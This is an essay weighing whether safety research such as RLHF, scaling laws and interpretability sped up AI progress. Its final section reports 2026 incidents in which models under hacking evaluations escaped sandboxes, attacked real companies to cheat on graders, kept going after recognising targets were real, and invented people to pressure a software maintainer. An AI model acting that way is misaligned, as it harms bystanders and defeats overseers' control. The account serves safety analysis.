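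In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so badly that Habryka described it as "economically unviable". He relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. A third suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, which largely determine whether companies release a product. This seems the most plausible form of Habryka's argument, because it explains how a method could make little difference in ordinary tests and still matter a lot commercially.

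An editorial in the newsletter Last Week in AI said that the most important lesson of ChatGPT for AI researchers was the value of human feedback. This supports Habryka's view only if the feedback that mattered was the comparisons rather than the written examples, which Christiano's alternative would also have used.

### Would others have developed it?

Habryka pointed out that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI had set up RLHF except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the time between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument.

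Habryka had asked for examples of RLHF teams that didn't descend from Christiano's circle. The obvious candidate is DeepMind, which presented its chatbot Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists Sparrow beside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as prominent uses of the method. But Sparrow doesn't clearly qualify, because Irving, who had led the early language-model work at OpenAI, co-wrote the Sparrow paper.

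Christiano relied more on the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have done this or something equally good anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

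Later training methods give Christiano some support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that much of the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1 used maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. A later stage added reward models based on human preferences. By then human feedback was one source of reward among several, and companies had strong reasons of their own to use reinforcement learning on language models. Frontier companies publish too little about their 2026 models for us to know how much human comparisons still contribute. We can't tell from this when someone else would have made RLHF work, and Habryka could answer that the early RLHF teams built tools and experience that made the later methods easier.

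### How many days?

Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google. He thought this total varied by about half from year to year and that products caused half of the variation. By these estimates, products caused $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that.

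Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was probably happy to accept an estimated increase in investment of 2% to 5%, which he thought could bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and speed it up three to five times as much as other AI spending. He also gave some weight to a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

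These estimates are about ChatGPT. To get from there to the effect of safety researchers, one can multiply four quantities:

days of acceleration = (added investment ÷ $10 billion) × (days gained per $10 billion) × (share due to RLHF) × (share of that caused by safety researchers)

The last share is the part of RLHF's contribution that would have been missing at the time without them. With $10 billion, 10 days, 50% and 50%, the result is 1 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 days. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The $10 billion and the 50% share for RLHF come from Habryka. The highest values for investment and for days gained (16 weeks) are also his. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how fast it grew, which gives the highest investment value. The 10 days fit Christiano's range. The remaining values are illustrative.

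| Input | Low | Middle | High | Days of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added investment | $5 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | 1.25 to 3.75 |
| Days gained per $10 billion | 5 | 10 | 112 | 1.25 to 28 |
| Share due to RLHF | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Share caused by safety researchers | 10% | 50% | 100% | 0.5 to 5 |

Safety researchers brought AGI closer by 36 minutes with every input at its lowest value, and by about five months with every input at its highest.

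None of these inputs can make the result negative, so to tell whether RLHF was a sign reversal, we have to compare the lost time with the research's benefit to safety. If that benefit was worth two weeks of extra preparation, it exceeds the loss in the middle case. Changing the investment or either share alone doesn't alter that, because none of them takes the loss above five days. Only the number of days gained per $10 billion can change the conclusion on its own. That number depends mainly on how much of the new money went towards AGI and how much ChatGPT intensified the race, which Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about.

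If others would soon have developed RLHF, safety researchers did less harm by developing it first, but they also did less good. Replaceability therefore matters less to whether their work was good or bad overall than the argument about it suggests. One commenter concluded that Christiano's defence, if true, made his work roughly neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters a lot. He held that safety researchers had RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have built it by the time it was. If so, safety research gained several years of benefit while speeding up AI progress only a little. But because he was mistaken about debate, those early years were worth less than he had hoped.

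The calculation also assumes that losing a day is always bad. Christiano didn't think that an early public awakening to AI did major harm, and thought it might even be good, because so little work to reduce the risk was going on each week in 2018. Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI laboratories. AI would probably also be harder to regulate if both companies were racing, and the number of days lost doesn't measure that harm.

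### The warnings about RLHF

Habryka said he had argued explicitly for two years that RLHF was removing commercial bottlenecks. He recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano thought a large effect was unlikely because people who wanted to advance capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it mattered so much commercially. Habryka added that some of the discussion had been online and might be worth looking up. Unless those dated comments are found, this is a private warning that he reported only after the event.

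Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, gave a better warning in 2020. His *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* rated ten areas of AI research, and gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness in preventing extinction. He expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers well enough to sell them things, which would help them release products faster. Progress in alignment generally, he wrote, "hastens the pace at which high-powered AI systems will be rolled out", leaving less time to agree on international treaties. He worried that both fields were about to grow rapidly in the 2020s and 2030s. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which he and David Krueger had published earlier that year, considered the possible harmful side effects of each research direction it proposed.

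Critch published his ratings about two years before ChatGPT and described how the harm would happen. His warning covered a whole field rather than OpenAI's project specifically, so it falls slightly short of the strictest standard, though anyone working on RLHF could have seen that it applied to them. It came too late for the 2017 paper but in time for InstructGPT. However, Critch thought commercial incentives would keep preference learning well supplied with researchers. He scored its neglect at one out of ten in 2020 and predicted zero by 2030. If a safety researcher had taken his advice and moved to another field, companies would, by his account, have continued developing preference learning anyway.

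## Scaling laws, interpretability and the order in which problems are solved

Safety research can speed up AI development in three ways. It can show companies what kind of spending reliably improves models. It can supply a technique that makes models more capable. It can also fix a fault that would have kept a product off the market. RLHF supplied a technique and, if Habryka is right, also fixed such a fault. Secrecy can keep a technique from rivals, but it doesn't stop a company from fixing its own model and releasing it sooner.

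### What ten times the compute buys

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which presented evidence that language models improve predictably with compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each model's *loss*, a score for how badly it predicts the next token, or piece of text. A model with a loss of L typically gives the correct token a probability of about e^−L, so a lower loss is better.

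If a developer has enough data and chooses the best model size for the budget, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to about 2.67, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

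These returns were dependable, though they look poor. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute with no sign of flattening at the top, although Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that it would have to flatten eventually. They also found that a model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. A company could therefore get a better model by using more chips, without a brilliant new design, and could estimate the improvement beforehand.

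A scaling curve may not continue beyond the data it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits to data because the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

The 2020 advice from Kaplan and colleagues was also partly wrong. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on bigger models. Under their formula, ten times the compute should go to a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only about 1.9 times as much data. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM came close to following this advice. Under a later scaling law, known as Chinchilla, models should be trained on much more data. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), following Chinchilla cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models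 the size of PaLM.

By that estimate, a company that followed the 2020 advice on its largest models wasted up to three quarters of its compute. The paper was a poor guide to spending efficiently, so if it sped up AI, it probably did so by persuading people that spending would pay off.

### Why safety researchers scaled the models

Four of the paper's ten authors, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The paper's abstract and introduction don't mention safety. But in a filmed conversation that Anthropic published years later, the company's cofounders gave two safety reasons for the work. Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another cofounder said the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI did the scaling work partly because forecasting AI trends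 would help people take the team and safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

Anthropic's founders have an obvious interest in remembering it this way, but some earlier evidence supports the first reason. In a 2019 interview, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

The problem with the second reason is that a forecast that convinces a government that powerful AI is coming will also help investors decide what to buy.

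Critics charge that these researchers helped bring about what they forecast. In Hao's account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He thought OpenAI should get ahead quickly and then withhold the model while working on safety. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models.

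Amodei's recollections only partly support the usual defence that scaling was coming anyway. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that OpenAI's leadership generally accepted that scaling would work, although many people inside and outside the company didn't. So OpenAI might well have scaled its models without any pressure from the safety team. But he also told Fortune (2023) that his group were "among the first believers" in adding compute, which suggests that others were not all about to do the same. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, urged his colleagues after GPT-3 to pool their compute for one giant model, but that Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT frightened them.

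The defence that scaling was coming anyway also weakens the stated motive. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety researchers must advance capabilities to study some problems. They reply that these researchers can work on the many neglected problems that don't require this, and let the rest of the field build the stronger models. Amodei's team could have waited for those models too, unless scaling wasn't coming anyway, in which case the team hastened it.

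One defense of the scaling work is that someone else would have built the models anyway and denied safety researchers access to them. This is plausible, since companies rarely give outsiders full access to their best systems. Under this defense, the value of the work depends on what the team learned from having strong models early, and the main thing it learned to do with them was RLHF.

Nobody seems to have clearly warned OpenAI about this when it mattered. The best-known early criticism of ever-larger language models, a paper that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru co-wrote, appeared in March 2021, fourteen months after the scaling laws. It dealt mainly with harms to people living now rather than a shorter time to AGI.

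### Should researchers publish interpretability work?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers in its *mechanistic* branch try to reverse engineer the computations that turn an input into an output. If an AI system could behave well in tests while planning something else, looking inside it might be the only way to detect this. But engineers who understand how a machine works can usually improve it too.

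Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether interpretability findings could increase capabilities faster than they help with alignment. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. However, two papers on capabilities had cited interpretability research as a core motivation. Better interpretability tools could also help engineers quickly check whether a model has learned what they wanted.

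They weren't reassured that interpretability research had done no harm so far, because they expected it to become more dangerous as it became more useful. It might have done little for capabilities only because it didn't yet explain much. One contributor to their essay thought that alignment would require enough understanding to write a program by hand, without training, that matched GPT-2. He expected anyone who could do that to be able to build far better AI too.

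In the comments under *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one reader argued that publishing was clearly good for relative progress because far more people worked on capabilities than on interpretability. The same imbalance can also support the opposite conclusion. If an insight is equally useful for both purposes, most of the people who pick it up will use it to build stronger models. But the larger group of capabilities researchers is also more likely to have found the insight without help, so the number of people in each field is not enough to determine whether publishing helps.

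Another commenter compared the two kinds of progress to parts of a single "tech tree". He thought that researchers who solve alignment will probably have worked out how to build powerful AI along the way, and that they often won't know which insights favoured safety until years after publishing them.

Secrecy can also slow interpretability research, which needs tools as well as ideas, and tools improve when thousands of people use them and complain about them. A commenter quoted in the discussion would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years' time if everyone could then easily look inside their models. Someone else guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capabilities research by around 10%. His opponent agreed that the effect could be substantial, but thought the norms would also slow interpretability and increase the danger on balance.

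Hobbhahn and Chan proposed *differential publishing*, in which researchers would show risky findings to a few trusted people first and publish low-risk ones widely. They warned against relying too much on past experience, because a few findings have most of the impact. Researchers who publish five minor results without harm learn little about what a major one will do, and once it is published, they can't take it back. Apart from any effect on speed, Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that companies may train models to pass published tests for deception, and the models could remain deceptive in ways the tests don't cover.

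*If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, another essay from this debate, goes a little further and encourages researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the most capable models. Its author supports interpretability research and mainly wanted people to admit there was a trade-off. Stephen Casper, who contributed to Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, thought that if work was too risky to publish, it might often be better not to do it.

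### From induction heads to H3

The two papers that worried people can be partly checked. Both drew on *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. An *induction head* is a small component of a language model that continues a pattern it has already seen. If "Harry" was followed by "Potter" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. The researchers suggested that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is processing. They had strong causal evidence for this in small, simplified models, but only correlations in larger ones.

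Most language models are transformers, whose attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary of earlier text. They need less computation on long texts but were worse at language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the claim that versions of these tasks account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from context. In one task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, specifically to solve the two tasks, and it also scored 100% on the marker task. Interpretability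 therefore did influence a later architecture, although part of H3's design also came from an existing method called linear attention.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text. The table gives each design's *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues trained all these models at about 125 million parameters.

| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
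|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (older design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer, for comparison | – | 20.6 (attention throughout) |

Without attention, H3 was much better than the older design. But the paper got noticed partly because the hybrid version of H3 beat the transformer, and the older design also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers. The H3 hybrid improved on that version of the older design by only 0.2, so most of its advantage over the transformer didn't depend on what Olsson and colleagues had discovered.

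At the time, defenders of publishing could also say that nothing of this kind had reached the most capable models. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. But Dao and Albert Gu later built on H3's design in Mamba, a state space model they released in December 2023, and AI21 Labs used Mamba layers in a commercial model the next year. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in efficient language models, cites the induction-heads paper, H3 and its successor Hyena, the second of the two papers that had caused concern. These links show that the idea stayed in use, but not that engineers would have missed the weakness in recall without it. Many engineers already wanted to process long texts with less compute.

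There is still little evidence that interpretability has improved the training of frontier models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little meaning. But the essay counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, and many people would call that ordinary engineering.

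A clearer case dates from August 2025, when researchers working with Anthropic published a method based on "persona vectors", which are patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. The researchers strengthened an unwanted pattern during further training, which reduced the training pressure on the model to acquire the trait itself. The method improves a model's behavior without making it smarter, so if it speeds up AI development at all, it probably does so by making the model easier to release.

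### Problems that leaders already recognise

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that some kinds of safety work may not be worth doing because they make models easier to release. Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow deployment until it is solved. An *illegible* problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy anyway. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for preventing extinction or permanent ruin.

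Suppose a company's leaders know that their new AI will help people make biological weapons, and they won't release it until somebody fixes this. They don't realise that it also gives persuasive but disastrous advice on moral questions. This second problem is a simplified version of one Dai lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. The current teams will solve the weapons problem in six years and the advice problem in five. The company releases the AI in year six, with both problems solved.

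Suppose that more researchers join the weapons team, which finishes in year three. The company releases the AI at once, two years before anyone can fix its advice, so the result is worse even though every researcher has done good work.

If the new researchers had instead explained the advice problem to the company's leaders, the release would have had to wait for both solutions. This is why Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it. He also notes that the value of working on a problem can change quickly. Once leaders understand the problem, further work on a solution may start to bring deployment forward.

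The example assumes that leaders will wait for solutions to the problems they recognise, but not to the others. It also assumes that no one can repair the AI's advice after release, and that fixing the weapons problem teaches researchers nothing about the advice problem. Readers criticised each of these assumptions.

Several doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and that about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. A customer made that decision, not a developer, but it suggests that an obvious fault needn't stop a deployment. If competition forces the company in the example to release its AI in year four regardless, the extra researchers only help, because the AI is released with one unsolved problem instead of two.

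Dai replied that his argument could be restricted to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". The logic is unchanged, but it then applies to far fewer projects, and a researcher choosing a project would have to guess which faults a company will tolerate.

Others expected leaders to tolerate most problems until AI improved enough to make them hard to ignore. On this view, much of the alignment research that seems legible to Dai still isn't legible to executives, and researchers should do it now so that a solution is ready when executives ask for one. This is a serious difficulty for Dai, because someone can accept his whole argument and still carry on with the same research.

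Another reader disliked the general form of the argument, that nobody should make an improvement if people would respond to it badly enough. Dai answered that people who build more powerful AI could defend their work the same way, since it also does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. The reader still saw a difference, because capabilities research builds the dangerous thing directly.

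Dai acknowledged Christiano's defence of RLHF, which is that aligning current models is a prerequisite for solving harder problems. Dai would ask Christiano whether some problems are even more obscure, and safer to work on. At least one commenter thought Dai hadn't gone far enough, because progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example.

Dai once thought nobody had cited an earlier statement of the argument, but a reader pointed to a 2023 talk by the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that they thought contained its core logic. Critch's 2020 warning about alignment research had also come close. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* discusses a related objection, that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. Dai's argument applies even when people are right about the problem they have solved,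 as the leaders in the example are when they believe the AI no longer helps people make weapons.

### Testing for capability externalities

Researchers could try to detect these effects before they publish. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both how much a method improves a safety score, such as accuracy at detecting unusual inputs, and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at classifying ordinary images. A method improves the balance between safety and capabilities if it raises the first without much affecting the second.

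Their questionnaire covers more broadly how a piece of research affects existential risk. Besides questions about speeding up AI and about general capabilities, it asks whether the work contributes to tasks that capabilities researchers already study, whether the skill it improves correlates with general intelligence in people, and whether its safety benefits accompany or result from advances in other capabilities or in the study of AI. The answers don't produce a score, and no single answer is decisive.

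In Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suggested asking a simpler question, whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to our understanding of models. He thought tracking indirect effects as well was too difficult and paralysing. He also thought researchers should worry more about what they choose to study than about whether to publish it.

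A fourth test, which follows from Dai's argument, is whether success would remove something that is holding back a release. The table applies all four tests to scaling laws, induction heads and RLHF. For scaling laws and RLHF, it counts any benefit to safety as "understanding of models" in Nanda's question.

| Test | Scaling laws | Induction heads | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | Clear concern: prediction, efficiency and scalability | Some concern: safety through the general study of AI | Clear concern: helpfulness and following instructions |
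| Two measurements | Lower loss for a given budget, with no safety score to compare | Little to measure, because the study altered models to test an explanation and not to improve them | Depends on whether helpfulness counts as a capability |
| Nanda's question | Yes | Probably no in advance | Partly, since the same training serves both purposes |
| Dai's argument | No obvious obstacle removed | No obvious obstacle removed | Yes, if bad behaviour was delaying products |

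All of these answers have the benefit of hindsight. Hendrycks and Mazeika published their tests in June 2022, after the scaling laws and the first work on RLHF had come out. But they applied the same reasoning to language models that companies were training on human preferences. Five months before ChatGPT was released, they warned that this training could make the models more generally intelligent because "users prefer smarter models".

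The measurements work least well for induction heads, because they record only what a method does to the researcher's own model, and a different group used the finding to design H3. The questionnaire works better here, but its question about the study of AI would raise the same concern about nearly all interpretability research, including work that never helps anyone build anything.

A method can pass the tests for reasons that also make companies less likely to use it. One worked example in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* is adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it. The method does well on capability externalities because it makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train. For the same reasons, the paper rates it as vulnerable to competitive pressure, and most companies that classify images don't use it.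 Hendrycks and Mazeika also note that other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models.

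## Safety tests that caused damage

A test for dangerous abilities can do harm while it is running, whereas research on RLHF and scaling laws could do harm only through what companies later built with it. In the summer of 2026, models taking tests of their hacking skills attacked real companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests.

### Why realistic tests are risky

A company needs to know whether its new model can break into computer networks before it can sensibly decide how to guard it or whether to release it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test for such abilities throughout training, and delay or pause it if the results are worrying enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how this works in practice. Testers give the model proxy tasks to see how close it is to a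 threshold for severe harm, and leave a safety margin because they can't test constantly.

A test that misses a dangerous ability may be worse than no test, because it can persuade a company to release the model. Testers therefore try to reproduce the worst case. They need the most capable model, since a weaker one may lack the ability. They switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, because an attacker might get past them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that testing without safeguards is worthwhile even if attackers are very unlikely to get past those safeguards, and that a model may be able to do more than the results show. Testers also want a realistic environment, which may include internet access, because a human hacker would have it.

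These choices also make an accident more likely. A more capable model can find routes that its testers overlooked, and without filters nothing blocks a harmful step. OpenAI later measured part of this effect in one hacking test, where its models' tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Realism adds a further danger. If a simulation is good enough, a model that strays out of it may not notice.

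### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Its agents, copies of the model that act on their own over many steps, were supposed to work separately from each other and without internet access.

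The agents got around both restrictions and went looking for answers. Starting on 11 July, they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also entered an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Most of the agents already had the correct answer, but they kept attacking because they wrongly thought the grader would also check how they had found it. This did not improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. OpenAI's security team noticed the attack on 19 July.

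OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to review what the agents had done. Redwood Research estimated that roughly 1,200 agents should have been isolated. The review was only partly independent. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and OpenAI chose the dates to examine (METR, 2026). The reviewers didn't assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

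OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that, among 141,006 test runs, the company had found six in which its Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The test environment, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, although Claude was told in its instructions that there was none.

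In four of the six runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for this but missed the site, which was not widely known. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's working data. It eventually recognised that the company was real and continued anyway.

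In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, including one at a security company. The model had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A third model, still in internal testing, broke into another organisation and stopped once it found evidence that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

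The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed its own case on 4 August, in which the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm, but it conceded that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on somebody being careful.

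Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate that may not hold elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which made them look impossible to solve by the intended route.

Anthropic's rate was much lower, at about one run in 23,500. Spot checks are unlikely to find events this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

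### Earlier warnings

Shevlane and colleagues gave the best public warning in May 2023, three years before these incidents. They listed "harms during the course of evaluation" as a hazard, which could arise because tests often expose a model to the outside world. In an extreme case, they wrote, a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so. They advised testers to adopt safety protocols. Two of the paper's coauthors worked at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, so people at both companies were familiar with the idea.

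This warning describes the mechanism and applies to testing in general, not to any particular test. By the standard used for OpenAI's founding and for RLHF, it is general and public. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which followed in July 2023, gave a weaker warning that was also general and public. It asked for tests that are "safe to perform", using sealed or simulated environments where necessary, but didn't predict what would happen if they weren't safe.

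Shevlane and colleagues also compared deliberately training a model to have a dangerous ability, especially by new methods, to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The comparison didn't cover testing a model that a company had already built for other reasons, as happened in 2026.

Later evidence made the danger easier to see. In June, a progress report by METR (2026) described a catalogue of incidents that included agents breaking out of test environments. Irregular had itself found that agents could turn to hacking without being told to. However, Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* was about agents working inside organisations and didn't apply the finding to tests like the ones Irregular was building.

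The most specific evidence was known only inside OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. These signs were observations, and OpenAI hasn't said that anyone objected to the test at the time. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the blogger thezvi called it obviously dangerous to leave such a model unsupervised with lowered safeguards. That seems right, but he wrote it after the breach.

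None of these warnings included a prediction that agents would attack an outside company to cheat on a test, but supervising the agents didn't require one. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

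### Did the tests do more harm than good?

The incidents harmed outsiders, but that doesn't mean the tests increased the overall risk from AI. The damage was limited, and the response to the incidents probably reduced that risk.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, also records a temporary halt in training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. AISI, which had allowed internet access by default in this kind of test, now requires staff to justify it.

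On 28 September OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The breach was not the only reason for this caution. OpenAI said it was tightening its safeguards partly because of what its forthcoming Astra model could do.

Without the tests, the same tendencies would probably have appeared anyway, and the developer would have known less about them. OpenAI's agents first found ways to communicate and reach the internet during ordinary training. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026) describes agents that tried to get past the security of several websites in May and June while doing routine data retrieval. On 18 June an OpenAI model gained access to non-public files on an Australian government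 statistics portal. The company told the agency responsible on 10 September.

Suppose a year of testing does 5 units of damage to outsiders but leads a company to fix a fault that would have done 100 units of damage after release. Testing is then 95 units better than not testing. If a supervised test would have found the same fault without the damage, the 5 units were still unnecessary. So the benefits of testing can justify the practice without excusing how somebody ran a particular test.

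There is some evidence that safer tests could have revealed much of the same behaviour. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) summarises follow-up reviews that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When Anthropic replayed the AISI test from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI also saw other models make similar attacks in fully simulated tests. These experiments showed more about how the models differ than the original accident did, and without a real victim, although the researchers knew what to look for because of the accident.

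Some safeguards can make a test less risky without making it much less realistic. Monitoring has little effect on realism if the model doesn't know about it. Restricting internet access reduces realism more, though AISI thinks finer controls can preserve most of what it needs. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic also had no such evidence until it searched.

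Not everyone has learned from these incidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three events in October, after all these disclosures, in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated its staff. The agents were taking part in a test of alignment, not hacking, that involved a company called Trajectory Labs. They accessed no private data. A more capable model might do much more damage in a test like this, so testing could still come to do more harm than good if models improve faster than the precautions.

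### Which warning signs applied

Most of the five warning signs would have pointed to dangers other than damage during the test itself. One sign is that impressive test results can draw attention to what AI can do, and Shevlane and colleagues worried that such results might encourage spending on cyberweapons. Another is that the techniques that bring out a dangerous ability could also help an attacker, which is why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes some of them as potentially too sensitive to share. A third sign, relying on later control of an organisation, wasn't relevant because the testers lost control of a model, not an organisation.

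The sign about incentives fits surprisingly well. Like the British hospitals that asked ambulances to slow down, the agents pursued the score in a way that defeated its purpose. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating before the test. But the sign was meant for people and institutions, and someone planning a hacking test probably wouldn't have thought to apply it to the model.

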